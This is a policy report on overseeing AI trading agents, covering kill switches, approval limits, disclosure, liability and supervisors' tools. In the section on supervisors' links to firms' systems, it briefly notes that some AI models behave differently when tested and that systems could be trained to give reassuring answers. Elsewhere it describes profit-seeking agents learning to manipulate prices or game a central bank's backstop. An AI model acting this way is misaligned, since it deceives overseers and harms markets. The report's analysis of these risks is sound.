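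A hard limit on the total value of the order would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. London did limit the order for each company's shares, but the FCA considered that limit, $2 billion, far too high to be effective. Citigroup had also loosened another control when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and had not since checked whether it still worked.

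The people monitoring the trades did worse than the software. Because of staff leave, the usual team had handed monitoring to another desk eight minutes before the mistake. That desk received 284 alerts about the order and escalated none. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team emailed about them 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

### Why people cannot approve every order

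A person who spends 30 seconds on each decision can check 960 in eight hours without a break. An agent that proposes one trade a second makes 28,800 proposals in that time, so one person can check about 3.3% of them. Checking them all would take 30 people, or 90 eight-hour shifts a day if the agent traded around the clock.

The firm could require approval only for trades above a certain value. If 2% of the agent's trades are worth more than $10,000, the person has 576 to check, which takes just under five hours. But the other 28,224 go through without review and could total $282 million, so the firm also needs a hard limit on the total value of unapproved trades.

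People may also approve proposals without really checking them, a tendency to defer to computers called automation bias. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who checks 960 a day will see about one bad proposal a day, and could approve everything and be right 99.9% of the time. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked US banking professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety. The most common answer was automation bias, named by 34%. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. A firm could measure that by mixing deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

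Poorly designed warnings make the problem worse. Citigroup's trader would have needed almost six hours to read all 711 warnings at 30 seconds each. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* suggests that the screen may have trained traders to click through its warnings. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. That might have helped at Citigroup, where the trader entered a number in the wrong box.

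Under EU rules, someone chosen by senior management must authorise each trading algorithm before the firm uses it, and again after any substantial update. This works less well for an AI agent, because its behaviour can change when a supplier updates the underlying model or when many small adjustments add up. ESMA treats retraining a model as a reason to consider testing it again.

The EU limit on repeated trades also makes supervising an agent manageable. If the limit is 1,000 trades, an agent that trades once a second stops about every 17 minutes, and a person has to restart it 28 times in eight hours. Before each restart, the person can review the agent's trades together and could spot a pattern, such as steady buying of one share, that would be hard to see in a single order.

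The EU's AI Act adds little human oversight of trading. CMS notes that the Act does not class AI trading as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) also consider the Act's oversight rules poorly suited to systems meant to run largely on their own.

### Using a kill switch in time

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says that a firm may use several systems to meet the EU's kill switch requirement, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any group of them. To stop one agent and leave the others running, the firm must know which agent placed each order. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a page in a trading program built to meet the EU rule, lets staff cancel orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm after a confirmation prompt.

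Cancelling an agent's orders does not necessarily stop the agent. If it is still running, it may detect the cancellation and place the orders again, so the firm must also block new orders or shut the agent down. If the agent has accounts at three brokers, the firm has to stop it at all three. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lets a firm that has lost control of its own systems ask the exchange to cancel its orders.

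Automatic triggers respond only to problems someone has foreseen. A switch that stops an agent after a 3% loss would not stop one that makes money by misleading other traders. Meghji, in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, worries more about a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. A kill switch cannot help in that case until monitoring reveals the problem.

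People can respond to problems that nobody foresaw, but they take longer than automatic limits. Suppose an agent that trades $10,000 a second goes wrong, an alert arrives after five seconds, and a person needs two more minutes to understand the problem and stop the agent. By then, the agent has traded $1.25 million. A hard limit on its total trading could have stopped it sooner, even if nobody understood what was wrong.

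Staff also need to know in advance who may use the switch, as Corporate Compliance Insights argues. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting its faulty router. EU rules require compliance staff to be in contact at all times with someone who can use the kill switch, and firms must test how to reach the right people outside trading hours. Employees may still hesitate if they expect blame for a false alarm, so a firm should say beforehand that it will support any reasonable decision to stop an agent.

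### Do 72% of US banks lack kill switches?

A widely repeated figure suggests that most US banks could not switch off a faulty AI system. It comes from the headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, which misstates the Wolters Kluwer survey. The survey asked 230 banking professionals, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" They chose from four answers:

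| Least prepared area | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reporting AI failures to regulators | 37.83% |
| Kill-switch protocols for AI models | 34.35% |
| Compensating or otherwise helping affected customers | 15.65% |
| Preparing for attacks on AI systems | 12.17% |

The 72% is the sum of the first two answers. Only about 79 people chose kill switches, and they were naming their bank's weakest area, not saying that it had no kill switch. A bank could have a good kill switch and be even better at everything else. A bank with no kill switch might be even less prepared to report failures, so its employee would have chosen that answer instead. The survey also counted people, not banks, and asked about AI in general, including systems for lending and detecting fraud.

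Wolters Kluwer (2026) had already made the same mistake as American Banker in its press release, which described the 34% as people saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The company sells compliance services to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared. The survey is reasonable evidence that many bankers worry about their ability to stop a faulty AI system, but it cannot show how many banks have no way to do it.

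### The positions left behind

A kill switch cancels orders but does not undo trades. This can be dangerous when a firm is hedging (holding one investment to offset the risk of another).

Suppose an agent plans to buy $10 million of shares. To hedge against a fall in the whole market, it also plans to sell $10 million of index futures, a position that gains value when the market falls. The kill switch cancels its remaining orders after it has bought all the shares but sold only $4 million of futures. The market then falls 5%, and the shares fall with it.

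| | Shares | Futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent had finished | −$500,000 | +$500,000 | $0 |
| After the kill switch | −$500,000 | +$200,000 | −$300,000 |

The agent may have been working perfectly. If someone had stopped all the firm's agents because one was faulty, the stop would have caused this loss. Stopping an agent after it has completed a hedge can also be risky, because some hedges, such as those for options, need adjusting as prices move.

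The firm could sell $6 million of shares straight away, but a rushed sale might push the price down. If many firms did the same, they could start a fire sale, as agents with automatic stop-losses did in Wang and Saxena's simulations. Completing the hedge by selling the missing $6 million of futures would often be better, as long as someone at the firm knows that the two trades belong together.

A firm might program its kill switch to allow only orders that shrink an existing position. If the switch looked at each investment separately, it would block the firm from selling more futures to offset its other holdings, because the sale would enlarge the futures position even though it would make the firm safer. The limits need to account for the firm's total risk, and agents should record which trades are meant to offset each other.

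The EU requirement to plan for open positions is therefore as important as the kill switch. A firm could plan to hand the positions to a human trader or to a simple algorithm with fixed rules. A human trader can take over only if the firm still employs someone who understands the agent's strategy, and fewer firms may do so as they rely more on agents.

### When many market makers stop at once

A kill switch that protects one market maker can harm the market if many other firms stop trading at the same time. Algorithmic trading firms are a major source of liquidity in many of the most actively traded markets, according to the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

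Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares within 1% of the current price. An investor could sell them 6,000 shares without lowering the price by more than 1%. But if volatile prices trigger the kill switches of eight market makers, offers for only 2,000 shares remain. The investor has to sell the other 4,000 at lower prices, and the bigger fall may trigger the last two market makers' switches as well, with all ten working as intended.

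EU rules require each firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without disrupting the market. A firm can test this for its own algorithms, but it does not know which competitors' algorithms would stop at the same time. Wang and Saxena's simulations do not settle whether a shutdown would disrupt the market, because their automatic halt froze agents acting for investors, not market makers that other traders depended on.

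Firms could reduce the danger by making kill switches respond mainly to faults in their own systems, such as a position that does not match their records, rather than to a fall in the market. A market maker worried about volatility could first offer to trade fewer shares and withdraw completely only if conditions got worse. A faulty agent should still stop at once, because a gradual shutdown would give it time to do more damage.

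These precautions would not help much if many market makers' agents were built on the same AI model and its supplier suddenly had to withdraw it. Each firm would then need a simpler backup system that didn't depend on that model and could keep offering to buy and sell, at least in small amounts.

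## What must firms disclose about their agents, and who is liable for them?

Even when a firm has limits and kill switches, outsiders cannot tell from them which orders come from AI agents, or who should pay when an agent makes a bad trade. Existing law only partly answers these questions because it usually assumes that a known person or firm is responsible for every order.

A firm could disclose its use of agents to the other side of a deal, the exchange, the supervisor or the public. Each can use the information differently, and the drawbacks of disclosure also depend on who receives it.

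### Telling the other side

Suppose a company is selling $5 million of bonds by chat message, and the buyer is an AI agent. If the company knows this, it can ask for proof that the agent has permission to spend the money, and have a person confirm an unusual price. The EU's AI Act gives people some of this protection. It requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This requirement makes no difference in an order book, where buyers and sellers normally don't learn each other's names.

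Disclosure can also make an agent easier to exploit. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic agent that lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters.

Telling the other side about an agent makes sense in a negotiation but not in an order book, where the damage could be much greater. Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents usually sold after a price fall if they were already losing money. A trader who knew that such agents owned much of a small company could short the stock, push the price down and buy back cheaply as the agents sold.

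### Labelling orders for the exchange

Since 2018, EU exchanges have kept records of the algorithms behind orders. For each order, a trading firm must identify the customer, the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm that executed it. The firm gives each algorithm a unique code. If thousands of strange orders arrive, the exchange can tell the firm which algorithm to stop, and the others can keep running. The codes add little work, because a well-run firm already needs to know which of its programs placed an order.

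But the codes don't show which AI model an agent runs on. A bank and a hedge fund could use the same model for agents coded 4471 and FALCON2, and the order records would not show the connection. The codes also cover only algorithms inside the trading firm. If a customer connects an agent to a broker, the record would normally name the customer and not show that software made the decision.

Adding the model's name and a mark identifying customers' agents would fill much of this gap. Robinhood, which keeps customers' agents in separate accounts, could add the mark automatically. A broker would still miss agents that log in through its ordinary website. The model's name is also only a clue to how an agent will behave, since Lopez-Lira's simulated traders shared a model but followed different instructions.

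Registering every agent would achieve less, because a customer can copy one a thousand times in a minute. The US brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, registers people instead. Since 2017 it has required the employees mainly responsible for designing a broker's share-trading algorithms to pass an exam and register. This gives investigators someone to question. But much of an AI agent's behaviour comes from its model's training, and the people who trained the model usually work for another company.

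### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

Supervisors need more detail, such as how a firm tested an agent and what limits apply to it. EU supervisors can already ask for this information about trading algorithms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. If a widely used model malfunctioned, a supervisor could use these registers to find many of the firms that depend on it.

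In 2015 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, tried to go further by proposing Regulation AT, short for "automated trading". Firms that connected their algorithms directly to an exchange would have had to register, test their programs and keep the source code where the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena. Firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret and that a leak from the agency could ruin them. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that the government should have to use the ordinary legal process to get the code.

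In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. CFTC staff would need either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval to see the code, and firms would have to register only if they traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. Many firms still objected, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. It instead adopted three broad principles for exchanges, one of which requires them to report serious disruptions to the CFTC.

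Source code would reveal much less about an AI agent than about an ordinary algorithm. An agent's code might do little more than send market data and a page of instructions to a model, then carry out the reply. A supervisor would learn more from the instructions, the model's version, the test results and a log of the agent's actions. Firms would guard their instructions and logs as closely as their source code, so a new rule could fail for the same reason. The 2016 compromise looks like a sensible starting point, because it left the records with the firm and required the supervisor to make a formal decision before seeing them.

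### When telling customers is not enough

In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive analytics, meaning technology that forecasts or steers investors' behaviour. The rule would have required brokers and investment advisers to identify any way such technology put the firm's interests ahead of its customers', and to remove the effect rather than just disclose the conflict.

If a broker earns more when customers trade options and trains its app's agent to maximise revenue, the agent could learn to steer people towards options even when they would do better without them. Few customers could detect this from a notice in the app. But critics complained that the SEC's proposed rule defined the technology so broadly that it could cover a spreadsheet, and the agency withdrew the rule in June 2025 along with 13 other proposals. A narrower version might still suit agents that brokers supply. It would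 have less effect on agents that customers bring themselves, since the broker does not choose those agents' goals.

Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply to trading agents because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most of its duties cover only high-risk systems. In finance, these are mainly systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy or that price life and health insurance. The Act would therefore require human oversight of an agent that decides on mortgage applications, but not of one that trades $1 billion of shares. Lenders and insurers have until December 2027 to comply with the high-risk duties.

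The Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Makers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which is not a financial supervisor. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what each company in the chain knows. Suppose a broker offers an agent that a start-up built on a large AI company's model. The broker sees the orders, the start-up knows the agent's instructions, and the AI company knows how it changed the model last week. Perhaps none of them knows enough to explain a bad trade.

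### What the public could learn

The public learns about trading agents mostly from what companies choose to announce. EU financial firms must report major technology failures to their supervisors within 24 hours of noticing them, but they do not have to publish the reports.

Published incident reports would let firms learn from each other's mistakes. Knight Capital failed to learn even from its own smaller accident a year earlier. If exchanges marked agents' orders, they could also publish the share of trading that agents account for, a figure that neither the UK survey nor Robinhood's announcements provide. The main risk is publishing too soon. A firm that announces a fault while it still holds the unwanted shares invites others to trade against it, and a bank that announces a fault might start a run. Publishing the reports a few months later, without firms' names, would avoid most of this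 harm, though customers could not then use them to choose a broker.

### Secrets and unread files

Traders have good reason to fear disclosing their strategies, because others can trade ahead of them, as happened to portfolio insurers in 1987. This is a strong argument against publishing strategies but a weaker one against showing them to a supervisor in confidence. Still, a supervisor that held the instructions of every large trading agent would be an obvious target for hackers, so it should collect only what it will use.

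A supervisor could not read every agent's logs. Suppose each of the 150,000 Robinhood customers with agent accounts has one agent, which makes one decision a day and writes a 2,000-word log. Together the agents would write 300 million words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 400 minutes a day gets through 100,000 words, so the supervisor would need 3,000 full-time readers for this one broker's customers. Software could search the logs faster, and Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that the CFTC is developing its own.

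Both objections are reasons to require short labels on every order and to keep detailed records at the firm until a supervisor asks for them. A computer can count the labels as they arrive. If the count shows that one model accounts for 60% of the selling in a share, the supervisor can request logs from only the few firms involved.

### One ruinous trade

Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* found no clear answer to who pays if a customer's agent goes rogue. Brokers had been connecting such agents for only about six months when it was published. Suppose a US customer with $20,000 at a broker connects an agent that a start-up sells and that runs on a large AI company's model. The customer turns off trade approval and tells the agent to buy $2,000 of shares in a small drug company. The agent misreads the instruction, borrows from the broker and buys $40,000 worth. That night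 the company's main drug fails a trial, and the shares open 60% lower.

| | As instructed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Money borrowed | None | $20,000 |
| Value after the fall | $800 | $16,000 |
| Loss | $1,200 | $24,000 |

The customer has lost the whole $20,000 and owes the broker another $4,000. The customer chose to risk the first $1,200, so the dispute is about the other $22,800.

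**The sellers** will almost certainly keep their money. US exchanges can cancel trades at prices far from the market, but this one took place at a normal price. Even trades at an absurd price may stand. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a crypto exchange in Singapore, made its software trade customers' coins with a market maker, B2C2, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. Because programs had made the trades, the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known, and found no intention to exploit a mistake. That test would be harder to apply to a learning agent, because its programmers may never have decided how it should respond to such a price.

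**The customer** usually bears the loss first, because brokers' contracts usually hold customers responsible for orders from their accounts. A customer could sue a human assistant who ignored an instruction, but not an AI system, which has no legal personality in the UK, as Mills notes, or in the US. The broker might argue that the customer was careless to turn off approval. But that choice looks more reasonable given that the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden, according to Finance Magnates, has called human approval unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading.

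**The broker** must limit customers' orders under the market access rule, but US customers may generally borrow half the price of the shares they buy, so this order could fall within the limits. The customer would have a much stronger claim against the broker if its app had offered a $2,000 cap on each trade and failed to enforce it. The claim would also be stronger if the broker had supplied the agent, because a US broker that recommends investments to ordinary customers must act in their best interest.

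**The start-up** is probably the best party to sue, since the misreading was a fault in its product. However, its terms may limit what it owes, and it may not have the money to pay. If one bad update cost 5,000 customers $22,800 each, their claims would total $114 million.

**The AI company** is harder to hold liable. The customer may have no contract with it, and UK and US courts seldom award damages for a purely financial loss caused by a stranger's carelessness. New EU rules on defective products cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for trading losses. In the UK, general-purpose AI tools can influence financial decisions without falling under the FCA's rules. Mills found that about 26% of people trust such tools for financial advice, though few realise they may have no formal route to compensation. The review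 therefore recommends that the FCA reconsider where its rules should apply.

Customers who bear the whole loss have a reason to write careful instructions, but brokers could prevent some mistakes more cheaply. If one customer in 10,000 suffers this error each year, the average loss is $2.28 per customer. Holding unusually large orders for confirmation might prevent half of these errors, saving $1.14 per customer at a cost to the broker of 50 cents each. A broker that bears none of the loss has little reason to spend that money.

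Making brokers pay for every mistake would let customers keep the profit when an agent took a wild risk and won, but claim it had misread their instructions when it lost. A saved copy of the instructions would settle many of these disputes. The companies could also share the cost. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to repay up to £85,000 to most people tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

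Liability for breaking the law is different from liability for losing money. In US futures markets, a principal is strictly liable for violations its agents commit in the course of their work, even ones it knew nothing about. The Risk Desk (2016) quotes a 1986 appeals court ruling that strict liability is "no stranger to the principal-agent relationship". The law refers to an "official, agent, or other person". A firm might argue that software is none of these, but this would probably fail because a court could treat the software's orders as the firm's own. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent for offences that require it, such as spoofing.

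### When a manager is responsible

The UK also holds individuals responsible for what happens inside a financial firm. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in those areas. To hold a manager liable for an agent's misconduct, the regulator must show that the manager did too little to prevent it. Mills thinks personal accountability could restrain firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of growth.

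In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. Although the case did not involve AI, managers who accept an AI company's assurances without checking them could face a similar charge. Most firms in the UK survey relied mainly on such assurances.

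Mills expects the regime to work well when people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or decide whether to follow its recommendations. It gets harder to apply when people only approve actions that AI has prepared, and hardest when they only watch an agent act within set limits. Managers would still be accountable, but might struggle to show that they had meaningful control. No firm asked Mills to change the regime, but many wanted to know which steps would count as reasonable. The FCA has promised examples of good and poor practice later in 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

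### Agents with no identifiable owner

Liability rules have little effect if nobody can find the person or firm responsible. At a CFTC forum on 28 October 2026, chairman Michael Selig gave the example of a household appliance that earns rewards on ether and puts them towards groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig asked whether developers should register, who is responsible for an agent's actions and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. The forum's agenda proposed no new rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views.

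US authorities have already taken legal action against an organisation with no obvious owner. In 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, a crypto trading platform that token holders ran by voting. It had no office, so the agency delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on its website and a post in its online forum. Nobody defended the case, and in 2023 a judge ordered the organisation to pay about $644,000 and shut down the site.

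Regulators have a harder time acting against software that nobody can change. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on some of the smart contracts behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto payments come from. The court held that these contracts were not anyone's property because nobody could alter them or stop others from using them.

An agent's owner is easier to identify before the agent starts trading. Mills wants every agent linked to a customer and to a mandate that the customer can withdraw. The review suggests setting standards for this through Open Finance, a UK programme for sharing customers' financial data between firms, but concedes that it may develop more slowly than the agents. Brokers and exchanges could then refuse orders from agents without these links. Agents could still trade through smart contracts that don't require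 a name, so regulators would have to check identities where people exchange crypto for ordinary money.

On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed "Regulation Customer Protection & Identification", a set of new protections for small investors. Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026) reports that the agency was responding to the growth in their trading. The proposal could also matter for agents, because clearinghouses, which guarantee trades, would have to accept some participants directly, according to AiSeek's *CFTC proposes retail protections, including direct clearing access* (2026). If those participants used agents, there might be no broker to identify the customer, cap the orders or share the loss.

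## Can supervisors and market rules keep pace with the agents?

Supervisors can probably keep pace only if they prepare their response before a crisis, because agents may sell before officials can meet. Most of the tools for this are still proposals. Exchanges and regulators could also change the market so that speed matters less and losses spread less easily.

### Why AI could speed up a crisis

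Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have made the most detailed argument that supervisors will fall behind. Their 2025 paper, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, starts with the choice every bank faces after a shock. A bank can stay, by keeping its investments or buying more, or run, by selling them and calling in loans. Staying is better if the trouble passes, but if a crisis follows, the first banks to run get the best prices.

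Several banks faced this choice in 2021, when the investment firm Archegos could not cover its losses. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted first and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura reacted most slowly and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to decide much faster whether to stay in a market or run, and often to decide the same way, because firms buy their models from a few suppliers and each system treats the others' trades as information. If the systems stay, they absorb the shock, but if they run, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Markets might therefore be calmer in most months but fall further in the worst ones, which would mislead a supervisor who judged risk by recent price swings.

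*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game-theory model in which the likelihood of a crisis depends partly on how well the authorities respond to AI. An AI system has more reason to pull its money out if it predicts that the authorities' help will arrive too late.

The argument that AI will make runs faster is stronger than the argument that AI systems will all join a run at the same time. Even without AI agents, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew a quarter of its deposits in a day. The second argument is weaker because Danielsson and Uthemann treat AI as a "rational maximising agent", and real models don't always behave like one. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same language model disagreed about whether to leave a fund.

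### Finding gaps in the rules

Danielsson and Uthemann also expect firms' AI to find gaps in the rules faster than supervisors can close them. People have long exploited such gaps. In 2008 Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, so that it looked less indebted in its published accounts. An AI system told to reduce the capital a bank needs could search through thousands of such arrangements, many of which might be legal.

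Some rules also assume that money moves slowly. The Systemic Risk Centre article by the same two economists questions the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals. If the rule assumes that 10% of a group of deposits will leave in that time, a bank with $100 million of those deposits needs $10 million. If customers' agents withdrew 25% of the deposits evenly over a ten-hour day, the $10 million would last four hours.

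Nobody has measured whether AI finds gaps faster than supervisors close them. The article's further claim that the authorities can do little or nothing to slow the move towards autonomous AI seems too pessimistic, because supervisors set the conditions under which banks and brokers may operate and could restrict what agents do without approval.

### Supervisors' own AI

Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to use AI themselves. Authorities in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan already use machine learning to look for anomalies in trading data, according to interest.co.nz. This helps them see what is happening, but it costs money and requires staff whom private firms also want to hire.

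A supervisor's model may also reproduce the firms' mistakes. If a bank's model misses one danger in ten and a supervisor's unrelated model also misses one in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred. If both use the same model and data, they still miss one in ten. Danielsson warns that supervisors could mistake agreement between the systems for evidence that all is well. The Bank of Korea runs its own platform on a domestic model, but even separately built models often learn from similar data.

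Legal limits on sharing data are another obstacle. One way to work within them is federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own records and shares only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Danielsson and Uthemann are too confident that outsiders could not reconstruct the records from the weights. Researchers have recovered training data from some models, so authorities would need further safeguards.

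### Direct links to firms' systems

A supervisor's AI could also question firms' AI. Suppose it asks the systems at ten banks how many government bonds they would sell if prices fell 3%. Each answers $2 billion, which looks harmless to each bank, but the total is $20 billion. The supervisor can then ask what the systems would do if those sales lowered prices by another 2%, and keep going until the selling fades or grows out of control. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, in which firms could change their plans as they learned what others were doing.

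Direct links to banks' AI systems would let a supervisor see a danger that no single bank can see, and perhaps limit it before it causes harm. But a firm could train its system to give reassuring answers, and some AI models behave differently when tested. A question asked during real trouble might start a run, because a system could infer that the supervisor was worried. The safest use is routine testing in calm periods, with enough false alarms mixed in that a question doesn't reveal whether the supervisor is worried. The links would also give hackers a new way into the banks.

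### Central bank support that starts automatically

Central banks usually decide case by case when to rescue a market. In September 2022, UK pension funds that had borrowed to invest in government bonds were caught in a fire sale. Five days after bond prices began to fall sharply, the Bank of England announced that it would buy bonds. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that there would be time for such a decision in a crisis driven by AI. They suggest lending that starts without human approval when market indicators reach set levels, and they say it may have to be open to large investment funds as well as banks.

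A central bank's promise to step in when markets fall by a set amount might prevent the crisis it is meant to repair. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, points out that if agents know the central bank will step in after a 5% fall, they have little reason to adopt strategies that pay only after a larger one. But he warns that a badly designed scheme would invite traders to exploit it.

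Suppose a bond trades at $97, and the central bank has promised to start buying at $95 and continue until the price returns to $97. An agent borrows a million bonds and sells them for an average of $96, which pushes the price to $95. When the central bank starts buying, the agent buys two million bonds at an average of $95.50. It returns one million and sells the rest at $97:

$96 million + $97 million − $191 million = $2 million profit

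An agent trained for profit could learn, without anyone suggesting it, to get a central bank to rescue a market that is not in trouble. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) tested whether a program that learns by trial and error could discover how to profit from the effect of its own trades on prices, and reports that such programs can. The study did not include a central bank, so it supports this worry only by analogy.

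Central bank lending against bonds is harder to exploit than central bank bond buying. The central bank might lend $85 against each $95 bond, at a higher interest rate than usual. The $10 gap, called a haircut, protects the central bank if the bond's price keeps falling. The agent has to repay the loan, so it can't make an easy profit by selling bonds to the central bank at a supported price. It could still gain if the loans calmed other sellers and prices recovered. Requiring the price to stay below $95 for half an hour would make the trigger harder to set off deliberately, but would also delay help by half an hour.

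A guaranteed rescue also encourages funds to borrow more in advance, whether people or agents run them. In 2025 the Bank of England opened applications for a facility that can lend to pension funds and insurers against government bonds, but officials still decide when to activate it. Before making such a facility automatic, a central bank could test it with learning agents in a simulated market to see whether they trigger it on purpose.

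### Halting faulty models

In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic (Breeden, 2026). She suggested that research could explore whether markets need controls to limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Her suggestion leaves open how anyone would identify the faulty models in time.

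Suppose 60% of the agents trading a company's shares use model A and account for half of the selling, while 10% use model B and account for 40%. Model B's agents are selling four times as much as their number would suggest, which looks suspicious, but they may belong to funds with more shares or more debt, or model B may have reacted sooner to genuine bad news. The exchange could not make this comparison today because the codes on orders identify algorithms, not the AI models behind them.

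A better test would be to give a copy of model B the same headline, portfolio and instructions outside the market. If it sold in response to a report the company had already denied, the error would be clear. This might take only minutes, but the supervisor would first need to get the instructions from the firm. There may also be no single faulty model to find. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, agents on all three models usually sold after the false headline. In August 2007, funds harmed each other by taking reasonable steps to limit their own losses.

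Stopping all agents' orders in the affected share for a few minutes while looking for the cause would therefore be more practical. The automatic halt in Wang and Saxena's simulations worked this way and did not depend on finding a fault. However, a real halt would also stop agents that were buying or acting as market makers. Danielsson adds that firms may depend so heavily on their AI systems that switching them off causes more disruption than leaving them on.

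Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents. *Dissecting AI Trading* is somewhat encouraging, because changing its simulated traders' instructions reduced the habits that feed bubbles. But a fund that told its agent not to sell in a crash could lose money to funds that gave no such instruction. Regulators would probably have to impose such a rule on all firms and check that they followed it.

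### "Wait and see"

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation would let regulators oversee the services those companies provide to the financial system.

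In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism on 1 April. Her letter lists regular surveys, meetings with firms, guidance on managing models and work with the AI Security Institute. She agrees that stress tests are useful and describes AI scenarios the Bank is preparing, but does not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test. The Treasury had not designated any company by that date, more than a year after the system began.

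Most of the Bank's work described in the letter is study and monitoring. That is defensible while so few agents trade with real authority, but it is harder to justify delaying measures that take years to set up, such as supervising AI suppliers or recording which model is behind an order.

One of the studies is Project Logos, a simulated market that the Bank is building with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Germany's central bank is also taking part. The project will compare language models with portfolio managers that follow fixed rules, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Researchers will study how the models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to limits, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. The BIS reported no results when it launched the project in June. Because the agents manage portfolios, the project may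 be more useful for understanding crowded investments than a five-minute crash.

International guidance has moved a little faster. In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026). Four cover how a firm governs AI and six cover how it manages AI's risks from development to use, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). In October the FSB said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, The Express Tribune reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

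This fits Breeden's view, since people would approve only the riskiest actions. But if firms required approval for any trade above $1 million, for example, 400 agents at different firms could still each sell $30,000 of the same stock without approval. The FSB's decisions are also not binding, so the practices will matter only where national regulators enforce them.

### Changing the market itself

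Other proposals would change how agents trade, borrow and choose their suppliers, but would do little to help people see what the agents are doing.

| Change | Ability it strengthens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent batch auctions | Limiting the advantage of speed | Everyone waits to trade |
| Speed bumps | Limiting the advantage of speed | Slower trading, and business may move elsewhere |
| Charges for crowded strategies | Limiting positions and debt | Less money available to trade, even in calm markets |
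| Limits on dependence on one AI provider | Limiting shared failures, and repairing the damage when a provider fails | Extra systems to buy and test, some of them less capable |
| Separate markets for agents | Limiting how far losses spread, and stopping transfers in a crisis | Agents become less useful |

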